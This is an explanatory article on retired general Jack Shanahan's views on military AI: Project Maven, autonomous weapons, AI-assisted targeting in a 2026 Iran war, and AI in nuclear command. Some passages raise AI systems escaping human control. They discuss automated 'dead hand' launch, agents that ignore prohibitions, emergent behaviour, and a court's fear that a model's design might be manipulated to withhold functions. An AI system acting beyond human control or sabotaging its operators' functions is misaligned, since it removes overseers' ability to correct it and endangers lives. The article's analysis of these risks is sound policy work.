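# Jack Shanahan on military AI: Project Maven, autonomous weapons, nuclear command and competition with China

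## Shanahan's career and the two Pentagon AI programmes he led

John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who directed the Pentagon's first two big attempts to put modern artificial intelligence into everyday military use. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video with AI, and founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2018 to spread AI across the Defense Department. Since retiring in 2020, Shanahan has argued publicly about autonomous weapons, AI-assisted targeting, nuclear command and rivalry with China, drawing largely on what he saw go right and wrong in those two programmes.

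Shanahan joined the Air Force in 1984 and spent most of his first fifteen years as a weapons systems officer in the back seats of F-4 and F-15E fighters, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017). After that he worked mainly in intelligence. He commanded the 25th Air Force, an intelligence and surveillance organisation of about 30,000 people, and in 2015 moved to the Pentagon office of the under secretary of defense for intelligence, where Project Maven started.

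Jack Shanahan became the JAIC's first director around the turn of 2019, some six months after Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan (no relation) ordered the centre's creation in June 2018. Jack Shanahan was still running Maven at the time of the order. In *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 12 March 2019, he put his time in the job at "a little over two months" (Shanahan, 2019). The official biography attached to the testimony starts his directorship in December 2018.

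Shanahan retired in the summer of 2020 after 36 years in the military. *Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*, a short biography from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), lists his later posts: adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank; non-resident senior fellow at a Johns Hopkins institute on America and China; and member of IST's committee on AI in nuclear command.

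### How Project Maven worked

By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than anyone could watch. Allen (2017), a defence analyst who later worked at the JAIC, wrote that a team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of what one drone's sensors collected, and that nobody looked at most of the rest. Analysts counted cars and people on a screen and typed the totals into a spreadsheet. Much of the footage showed only cloud, or the ground below a drone on its way somewhere else. "We're not going to solve it by throwing more people at the problem," Shanahan told Government Executive.

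He gave the problem to a Marine colonel on his staff, Drew Cukor. Shanahan told Atkinson and Whisman in 2021, in *AI and Defense Innovation, With Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan*, that Cukor found nothing inside the department that was ready to field. Commercial firms, however, had computer vision, software that picks out objects in images. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work signed the founding memo in April 2017. The team had six people, none of them an AI expert.

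Outside advisers had urged the Pentagon to begin with a narrow problem that had plenty of data, where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm. Drone video was plentiful, but it is less clear that the stakes were low. Nearly all of the video came from the war against the Islamic State, and Allen pointed out at the time that drone surveillance can help determine whether a person may lawfully be attacked.

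The team first had to get hold of the video. Shanahan remembers people driving pickup trucks from site to site to collect tapes. Staff then cleaned the footage and labelled by hand what each image contained. The first training sets took more than 150,000 labelled images. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* gives 38 classes of object as the initial focus. Engineers used the labelled images to train a neural network, a program that adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the examples. They had to build their own clusters of graphics processors because the department's existing computers were nearly useless for this work.

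The trained model then ran on new video. It drew a box around each object it recognised, labelled it by class and tracked it across the screen, while a Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur placed the object on a map. An analyst watched and corrected mistakes, and the corrections provided training data for the next version.

In December 2017 Project Maven deployed its software to an undisclosed site in the Middle East to analyse video from ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that a few days into the trial the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time. After just over a week and several updates, accuracy had risen to around 80 per cent. Shanahan said the software did poorly at first because the site had more scrub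 and fewer buildings than the training footage, as well as animals that did not appear in it.

These are the only early error rates with a decent source, but they are weak evidence. They come from a programme with every reason to show progress, and a single percentage does not separate the vehicles the model missed from its false detections. They also do not show whether one analyst could do the work of two or three, as Cukor had promised. Shanahan has not oversold these figures. In 2021 he called the first algorithm "relatively crude and brittle". "Brittle" here means that it failed when conditions changed.

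Maven's models were still brittle after the first version. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, gives an example in the podcast *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). When American officers used Maven to track Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms were not ready for snow or tanks, and the officers had to gather new satellite images and get the models retrained overnight. Military vision models need retraining as conditions change, which is a large part of why Shanahan insists on testing throughout a system's life.

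Maven was originally a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers, ranks or recommends options while a person makes the decision. Writers on military AI distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve each action, from a human "on the loop", who can step in while supervising a machine that acts by itself. Maven kept its analysts in the loop, and Cukor said in 2017 that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon".

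Keeping a person involved does little good if that person stops checking the machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine more than its reliability warrants. The danger grows as the software improves, because people are more tempted to trust software that has been right all month than software that is wrong two times in five. Manson asks whether a Maven operator today, with seconds to decide, would first doubt the machine or his own judgment.

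### The Google protest

Maven signed four start-ups within about four months and Google two months later, which Shanahan called "a stunning development". Google's part became public in the spring of 2018. In April more than 3,000 employees urged the company in a letter to leave Maven, arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war", according to *Google Versus the Pentagon*. C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD’s controversial Project Maven initiative* quotes reporting that some employees were outraged at helping with surveillance for drone operations, while others worried about the ethics of machine learning more broadly. A separate, much smaller petition asked Amazon, Microsoft and IBM not to pick up the work.

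Google gave way to its staff. In May the head of its cloud business, Diane Greene, told employees that the company would not seek another Maven contract. Chief executive Sundar Pichai then confirmed this publicly and announced that Google would not build AI for weapons. A commentary carried by CNAS (2018) noted that he left open the possibility of military work on cybersecurity, training and recruitment. Nothing suggests that the quality of the work was at issue. Shanahan said the Google engineers on Maven were "absolutely world class" and were not the ones protesting. Robert Work, who had left office by then, complained that the company had created an "enormous moral hazard".

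In November 2019, Shanahan said of Maven, "We lost the narrative very quickly" (Breaking Defense, 2019). He blamed a lack of transparency, which he attributed partly to Google's reluctance to discuss its role. He thought another company would have met the same trouble sooner or later. He insisted that Maven was "not a weapons project", since it analysed video from unarmed drones.

That reading is about half right. Secrecy did make things worse, and the 2018 software only put boxes on a screen. But the employees were also asking where the work was heading, with good reason. In May 2017 Shanahan himself had named targeting among the uses he saw for the technology. Cukor wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot, take the coordinates and strike, and by Manson's account Google was supposed to build it. Fuller disclosure of these plans would have strengthened the protesters'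 argument.

Shanahan seems to have moved somewhat towards them since. In a 2025 interview, Sandhills Sentinel's *Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan on AI, the Pentagon & Why It Matters*, he said that technology should advance with the consent of "the governed, not just the governors", and that the public deserves to understand the risks of autonomous weapons as well as the opportunities.

### The JAIC and the ethics principles

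Shanahan began at the JAIC with non-combat projects. One predicted when parts of H-60 helicopters would need maintenance. He told the Senate he chose it because there was enough data to train on, the return would be measurable, and the services were under orders to keep more aircraft ready to fly. Another reused Maven's tools to help federal agencies respond to wildfires and hurricanes by finding and mapping the damage faster. The centre also had to coordinate every departmental AI project worth more than $15 million a year, though it did not control their budgets or how the services ran them.

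When the JAIC was just over a year old, Shanahan told the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that the department would try AI in "lower-consequence operations" before applying it to combat, so that it could learn to manage such projects without risking lives. Mistakes in these operations can still be fatal, for example if a model overlooks a failing helicopter part. In the same interview, Shanahan said the centre was already beginning a warfighting initiative that included targeting and faster links between sensors and weapons.

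Shanahan's slogan for how AI should enter any task is "augment, accelerate, automate". The software should first help a person do the job, then speed the job up, and only then take over the mind-numbing part. He had already used the three verbs to describe Maven in his 2019 testimony, before he retired.

In February 2020 the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had proposed them after a consultation in which the JAIC took part, and Shanahan says he helped with the drafting. In plain words they require the following:

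- **Responsible:** people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and stay answerable for what the system does.
- **Equitable:** developers take deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the staff involved understand the technology, and others can audit its data and methods.
- **Reliable:** each system has a defined use, and the department tests it for that use throughout its life.
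- **Governable:** operators can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

Shanahan told the Combating Terrorism Center that if the military could not use AI ethically and responsibly for a mission, it would not use AI for that mission. How strict this rule is depends on how the principles behind it are worded, and "appropriate" is open to interpretation. The Pentagon's 2026 negotiations with the AI company Anthropic were partly about the same word in a different policy. Shanahan set up a Responsible AI division at the JAIC to put the principles into practice. He told the Sandhills Sentinel that writing them "was the easy part", and asked what "governable" would even mean in code.

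### Maven by late 2026

When Google left, Cukor took his idea of a clickable map to Palantir, a data-analysis company. The result was the Maven Smart System, which combines many sources of information on one digital map and helps officers find and choose targets. Bateman and Manson report that the system uses about 179 data feeds, with drone video now only one kind among them, and that every US combatant command has it. The system now also includes a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on very large amounts of text to produce language. LLMs, which did not exist in usable form in 2017, are the kind of model behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. By Manson's account, the LLM in Maven speeds up the steps between a detection and a decision, while computer vision still finds the targets in the imagery.

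*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a senior Pentagon official's statement in September that the system had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000, with the war in Iran driving much of the demand. In March the deputy defense secretary had ordered that it become a program of record, which gives it a settled place in the defence budget. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps made accounts available from 1 October to authorised personnel at every level of its covered commands. It puts the ceiling on Palantir's contract at nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Maven's original price was about $70 million. The Coast Guard included the system in its November plans, according to *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Cameron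 Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the system now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as fighting.

The Pentagon merged the JAIC into a Chief Digital and AI Office, which also took over the Maven Smart System. In the autumn of 2026 it renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence". The office has since cut its public list of leaders to two names. In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reports that Pentagon spokespersons would not say who was now in charge of the Maven Smart System.

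## Autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting

Shanahan has wanted AI in American weapons since his time in uniform. At a Georgetown University conference in 2019, while he was running the JAIC, he said the military would use AI in weapons "to give us a competitive advantage", save lives and deter war. He believed better information could reduce civilian deaths but never eliminate them. According to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*, he would not "go straight to 'lethal autonomous weapons systems'", a term the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had popularized while seeking a worldwide ban. He promised that the military would use experiments, simulations and wargames to learn what each system could and could not do before fielding it.

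A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A missile that flies to coordinates an officer chose beforehand is not fully autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance. Shanahan drew this distinction at the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, held just over three months into the 2026 war. He said that nothing in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase he said people could parse all day, and requires senior officials to review such weapons before design and again before fielding.

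An underwater drone often cannot contact its operators before it has to act. An engineering subcommittee Shanahan was associated with spent over a year on that scenario. His main worry was a technical one, that the drone's model would need regular updates, as Maven's did, and engineers had no easy way to send them underwater.

Shanahan's best-known statement on weapons is about large language models (LLMs). In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to drop two limits on the military use of its models, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Shanahan wrote on LinkedIn that "no LLM, anywhere, in its current form" should be a candidate for a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and that it was "ludicrous even to suggest it". Marcus, a prominent critic of LLMs, reprinted the remarks in *Retired US Air Force General Jack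 Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Shanahan also called Anthropic's limits "reasonable". He admitted that people would expect him to take the Pentagon's side because he had been in the middle of the Google protest, but said he was sympathetic to Anthropic's position, "more so than I was to Google's in 2018".

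Shanahan's statement does not apply to most plausible autonomous weapons. A drone that recognises tanks and dives at them, for example, needs computer vision but no language model. The statement therefore does not contradict what he said in 2019. In the same week he went further, writing that LLMs were "not ready for prime time in national security settings". By then Claude had been part of the Maven Smart System for over a year, and within days American forces were using the two together to plan strikes on Iran.

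### Whether LLMs are reliable enough

Shanahan's phrase "in its current form" limits his judgment to the models of early 2026. Stronger models have come out since, but even these can be poor at basic visual skills. *HumanSightBench* (2026), published in November, tested leading models on 2,876 visual questions. No model was best at everything, and a high overall score could hide a weak skill. A weapon that relies on a model with a good average score could therefore still fail when identifying a target depends on the weak skill.

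The clearest weakness was counting, where accuracy ranged from 4.6 to 27.5 per cent. Before the researchers added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, all eight models failed 461 questions in all three runs, including more than half of the counting questions. Project Maven set out to relieve drone analysts of counting cars and people. These scores are a good reason not to give that whole job to an LLM, but they are weak evidence about Maven's detections, because Maven still uses specialised vision models for that work.

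An autonomous weapon would also have to notice its own mistakes. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive puzzles in which they click and drag objects on a screen. Misperception caused 57 per cent of the failures, and the models often misread the results of their own moves. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Most of the difference came from Astra reading the screen better.

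Neither test resembles combat, where the other side hides and deceives. Shanahan's remarks to the Council on Foreign Relations contain the beginnings of a standard for deciding when a model is no longer in its "current form". He wants independent evaluation and a period of experiment before any frontier model (one of the most capable commercial ones) is used in or near combat. He also wants the military to use real data to compare people alone, machines alone and the two together. He said that in his Maven days, people sometimes held machines to a higher standard than humans, even though humans also make plenty of mistakes.

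By that standard, the military would need to know the error rate in the conditions where it meant to use the weapon, and to show that trained people did no better. A better benchmark score would not be enough. Shanahan was not convinced that anyone was doing the independent testing before the military used the models in war.

### Who sets the limits

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers before the dispute began. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Officials threatened to cancel the contract, to label the company a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production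 Act, a Cold War law, to force it to comply. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He refused on 26 February, and in early March the Pentagon applied the label and ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The Pentagon had a serious case. In a democracy, decisions about force belong to elected leaders and the officers who answer to them. Anthropic's executives don't answer to voters or Congress, and a supplier whose software sits inside classified systems could gain leverage over operations it knows little about. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". He added that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that the Pentagon did not want autonomous weapons without human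 involvement. If so, the only effect of the limits was to give a company a veto.

That reply works for surveillance but much less well for weapons. Parnell could not call autonomous weapons illegal, because the Pentagon's directive allows them after review, and the Pentagon can rewrite that directive. "Any lawful use" therefore covers the use Anthropic wanted to exclude. Anthropic also complained that the compromise wording came with legal language that would let officials ignore the safeguards at will.

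Still, a company's limits apply only to that company. OpenAI, Google and xAI also had military contracts, and OpenAI and Google employees warned in an open letter that the Pentagon was playing the firms off against one another. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, saying in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. All the Maven work had moved months earlier. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. He also conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of Anthropic.

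Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, doubt that the military has stopped relying on Claude. But the reports of difficulty they cite are from March, and Michael's account is six months newer, though he has good reason to make the switch sound easy. If he is right, Anthropic's refusal led the military to change suppliers but did little to change the practice.

The courts have not settled who should decide. Their two rulings on Anthropic were about how the government may treat a supplier. In the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a different law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably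 feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national security functions.

That leaves Congress, which could write a limit that binds every supplier and every defense secretary, though it would have to word the limit tightly. A 2019 law directed the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties, and the Biden administration set up teams that helped commanders check targets and draw up no-strike lists. Hegseth then cut those teams by 90 per cent, according to Michigan Public (2026). Toh and Mullins argue that the government also needs enough expertise of its own to oversee what it buys. Shanahan's position fits any of these arrangements, because calling Anthropic's limits reasonable doesn't imply that Anthropic should set them. The Pentagon could have adopted the same limits itself.

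### Human approval in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Anthropic's deadline ran out. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how officers used the Maven Smart System in the war. Once an officer selected a target on the screen, the software proposed a unit to strike it, a route and a munition. After the strike, the system could review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Shanahan called this "right-click to kill".

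Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The White House counted over 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

Accounts of what the language models contributed differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. American officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) attributes 2,000 of some 5,000 targets in 96 hours to Grok. The accounts may differ partly because of terminology, since a "point of interest" becomes a target once someone nominates it.

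The military answers all such worries by saying that a human approves every strike. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who spoke alongside Shanahan, estimated about seventy seconds per decision. Both figures probably make the first day look more rushed than it was, because several teams can work at once and many of the first targets probably came from lists that the military had compiled over years.

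The military calls these deliberate targets. Dynamic targets, such as a commander leaving a bunker, turn up during the fighting, and AI plays a much larger part in finding them. Software or an analyst finds the target, somebody nominates it, and a senior officer, usually a three-star general, decides whether to hit it. Shanahan said this process can take less than ten minutes. He expects the danger to grow as a war goes on. After about two weeks working through the deliberate list, he said, commanders start asking for more targets, and staff under that pressure may begin "rubber-stamping" whatever the software produces.

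He also doubts that the numbers are worth boasting about. He said a campaign might need to hit only ten targets, if those ten bring down the regime. In May he told ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* that the operation was "bereft of strategic thought", and that he felt bad for the people doing the targeting.

Nobody has published figures showing whether human approval worked. Feldstein cited reports of an error rate of around 10 per cent for the AI targeting systems Israel used in Gaza, and knew of no equivalent figure for Iran. Shanahan strongly agreed that the military should measure error rates. Until it does, we will not know how many bad targets human reviewers catch, even if a human approves every strike.

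### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Woodcock and Dorsey give a death toll of at least 157, including 120 schoolchildren; Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* gives at least 165, and Klare gives more than 170. Officials told reporters in March that a preliminary inquiry pointed to American responsibility, but according to Newsweek, the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

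The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and the military still thought it was. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. A letter published by Senator Kaine's office criticises the department for repeatedly revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

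The analyst's note never reached commanders, but a more general warning may have. Common Dreams, citing a CNN report, writes that senior officers received messages that the Iranian target list was out of date and bypassed those messages for the sake of "expediency".

Officials told The New York Times that human error was more likely than new technology to have caused the school strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same view from interviews with former officers and people familiar with the campaign. The compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen well in advance. New walls and a separate entrance were visible from space, and Iranian business listings included the school. Shanahan agrees that AI was not the root cause, though he said he had few facts and was relying on 36 years' experience. He thinks AI could have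 prevented the strike by comparing the target list with a public source such as Google Maps.

Woodcock and Dorsey, both specialists in international law, think this is the wrong question. In their account, AI did not create the bad intelligence, but it let the military act on that intelligence faster than anyone could check it, and it reduced officers to approving what the system showed them. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Verification takes time, and a step that looks inefficient to a software designer may be the one in which someone checks how old a photograph is.

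This is a good argument about fast targeting in general, but it doesn't fit Minab well. The military had about seven years to correct the entry, and fast software does not explain why nobody did. Speed could explain why nobody caught the mistake in the last day or two before the strike, when reviewers would normally have checked again. The public evidence does not show whether they did so, or how much of what they saw came from Maven. Shanahan's fear of rubber-stamping also applies better to the later weeks of the war than to its first morning.

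Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He called targeting a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. The Pentagon had been cutting these trained people while it bought faster software. This somewhat weakens his own hopes for AI, because a cross-check that flags a school is useful only if a trained person has time to review the flag.

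### The case for a ban

A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because Maven is a decision-support system and people ordered the strike. Campaigners want a ban for other reasons, including that it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a death if no person chose the target. The Pentagon's directive binds only the United States, and a future secretary can change it, whereas a treaty would bind all its members and ease each one's fear that the others are going ahead with such weapons. Campaigners also argue that these weapons are easiest to prohibit before they become common. There may still be time to do so, since the Council on Foreign Relations panel heard in June that nobody had yet fielded a true AI-controlled swarm, and that one Ukrainian operator might control five to ten drones at once. But activists say that drones able to strike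 independently have already appeared in a few conflicts.

Hawks counter that having to wait for human approval could put American machines at a severe disadvantage against Russian or Chinese ones that don't wait. Shanahan's objection in 2019 was milder. He preferred to start with international norms rather than formal arms control, and he hoped that AI would spare civilians. If a machine made fewer fatal mistakes than a tired crew, a ban would lead to more deaths. No public evidence from Iran shows that any machine does, and by Shanahan's own rule only data can settle the question.

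Governments met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, as Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). On 21 November they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief calling the agreement a "significant achievement" and a campaigner calling it "pushing the can down the road". The talks take place under a weapons convention ratified by 128 countries, any of which can block the result because decisions require consensus.

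## AI in nuclear command and control

When Shanahan promised AI for American weapons at the Georgetown conference in 2019, he made an exception for nuclear command and control, saying "there is one area where I pause". An article had just proposed that the United States build a "dead hand", a system that would order a nuclear launch if an attack killed the country's leaders. Breaking Defense reported that his "immediate answer" was "No. We do not." He thought the technology was immature, and he called launching nuclear weapons "the ultimate human decision". The JAIC had no part in the Pentagon's multi-billion-dollar replacement of its Cold War nuclear command systems.

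### The "dead hand" proposal

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made the proposal. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises their argument that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave a president very little time to respond. A first strike might destroy the command system before any order went out. They argue that if a machine guaranteed retaliation, an enemy would have less reason to strike first.

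The Soviet original was less automatic than its name suggests, because a person still had to order the launch. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to check for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and had also lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a bunker.

The obvious danger is a false alarm. In November 1979 a training tape ended up in a working American warning computer and set off an alert. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article on the costs and benefits of using AI in nuclear command, points out that a realistic training tape contains exactly the data a real attack would produce. An AI that judged by the sensor data alone would almost certainly have reported an attack, because someone had to look beyond that data to see the mistake.

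A government might also want such a machine because handing the launch decision to a computer might make a nuclear threat more believable, a possibility that Schwartz and Horowitz tested. In the same way, a driver who throws away the steering wheel in a game of chicken tends to win, because the other driver can see that he can't swerve.

In a survey experiment, 800 British adults imagined a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin to NATO. Half then read an explicit nuclear threat that left the decision to Putin, and half read one that an AI system would carry out automatically. Those who read the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the other group did, and saw a greater risk of an accidental launch. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 per cent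 of the other group.

A second experiment, on about 1,060 people, left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but automation no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to defy the threat. By contrast, 117 members of the British parliament found the two threats about equally credible but were about nine points less likely to support defying the automated one.

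These results are too uneven to show that automation wins nuclear standoffs. The researchers also told every participant that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on, which a real government would struggle to prove to its enemy. But the experiment does suggest that some states might be tempted to automate, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar point about weaker states that are losing ground. Shanahan answered "no" for the United States, which needs such a threat less than those states do.

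### What the pledges leave out

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said something similar. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, an article for Arms Control Today, Shanahan (2025) welcomed the Biden-Xi statement but thought it drew attention away from a harder problem, the use of AI in the systems surrounding nuclear launch. He argued that governments understand the danger of automated launch and can prohibit it fairly easily, whereas AI in the surrounding systems could give leaders false confidence in information they don't know AI has shaped.

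His argument depends on two terms that people often confuse. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of the president's authority over nuclear weapons. American doctrine divides it into five functions:

- **Force management:** assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the nuclear forces.
- **Planning:** writing and revising plans for using the weapons.
- **Situation monitoring:** collecting and assessing information about forces, possible targets and events around the world.
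- **Decision-making:** reviewing the situation and consulting on whether to use the weapons.
- **Force direction:** carrying out the decision, including a decision to stop an attack or disable weapons.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more ordinary sensors and networks feed, or could feed, information into them. In some crises leaders would have weeks to deliberate, but they would have only minutes to decide whether to launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming missiles land.

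The Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. American policy goes further and commits to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, but even that may guarantee little. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the president. This chain would meet the requirement because a human makes the final decision, but that human would know only what the automated system had reported.

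### How an error could reach a president

Shanahan's first worry is that one model's error could spread through connected systems. A small mistake in one place could have large effects further up, especially if tired people under pressure trusted the output too much. Enemies could also cause such mistakes by corrupting data or faking a leader's voice.

A simple calculation, which is not Shanahan's, illustrates why shared errors matter. If two warning reports are each false 1 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be false once in 10,000 cases, so a second report is strong confirmation. If both repeat one model's error, both will be false once in 100 cases, and the second report adds nothing. Even if only a tenth of each report's errors come from a shared model, both will be false about once in 925 cases, nearly eleven times as often as with full independence. An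 officer looking at two matching reports could not tell which of these situations applied.

Shanahan also warns of emergent behaviour, meaning outcomes that nobody programmed and that arise when several models interact. Testing each model separately might not reveal it.

AI can also influence nuclear decisions from outside the nuclear system, through intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and decision-support software. Shanahan names Project Maven's computer vision as an example. Every US combatant command now has the Maven Smart System, including Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. This doesn't prove that Maven's output has ever entered a nuclear assessment, but it does mean that people who use NC3 would still have AI in their work even if NC3 itself had none.

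Shanahan considers large language models a more immediate nuclear danger than most people realise. An analyst might use one to summarise reports for an unrelated purpose, and the summary might then be used in nuclear planning with no mention that a model wrote it. In 2025 he judged even the most advanced models too brittle, biased and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He also pointed out that they have almost no real cases to learn from.

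His last worry is AI agents, which pursue goals across several systems with little supervision. He argues that giving an agent a task is much easier than enforcing a list of things it must never do. He doubts that agents will ever be safe enough to use in or around NC3.

AI could also make nuclear war more likely even if no country used it in its command system. Countries hide some of their missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers so that they can strike back after a surprise attack. Shanahan writes that if AI helped an enemy find and track these missiles, a country might lose confidence that enough of them would survive. In a crisis, it would then have a reason to fire first. A promise to keep humans in charge of launches would not reduce this risk, because a frightened human could also decide to fire first.

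### Speed, warning and the fallible human

General Anthony Cotton, who then led Strategic Command, argued in 2024 that advanced AI would give commanders "decision advantage" and strengthen deterrence. In a debate reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that AI could give the president longer to think if it identified a missile and its path faster. An intercontinental missile takes at most half an hour to arrive, and the time staff spend working out what they are seeing reduces the time the president has to decide.

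Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the group that wrote Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, replied that there is no training data for a nuclear war. A warning model might work well for years in peacetime, then fail in its first real crisis, after people had learned to trust it. Mineiro also assumes that the president will get the minutes saved, but they may disappear if everyone comes to expect a faster answer. Experts at a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) heard that delay can calm a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk.

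Some uses of AI could make nuclear weapons safer. Schwartz and Horowitz list more accurate early warning, searches for weaknesses in a country's own NC3, and help verifying that other countries comply with arms control agreements. Predictive maintenance, which Shanahan introduced for helicopters at the JAIC, could let crews replace missile parts before they fail. Shanahan accepts much of this and expects AI to be highly valuable in weapon safety and security, but he thinks the risks outweigh the benefits when AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces the human role in them.

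He is "equally wary" of people who dismiss a machine's findings and trust their instincts. Two Soviet cases from 1983, both described by Schwartz and Horowitz, show why it is hard to choose between human and machine. In September a warning system reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. In the same period the Soviets were using a computer program to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and they fed it selected data that fitted their existing beliefs about American aggression. Its results contributed to a war scare in which they raised the readiness of their nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

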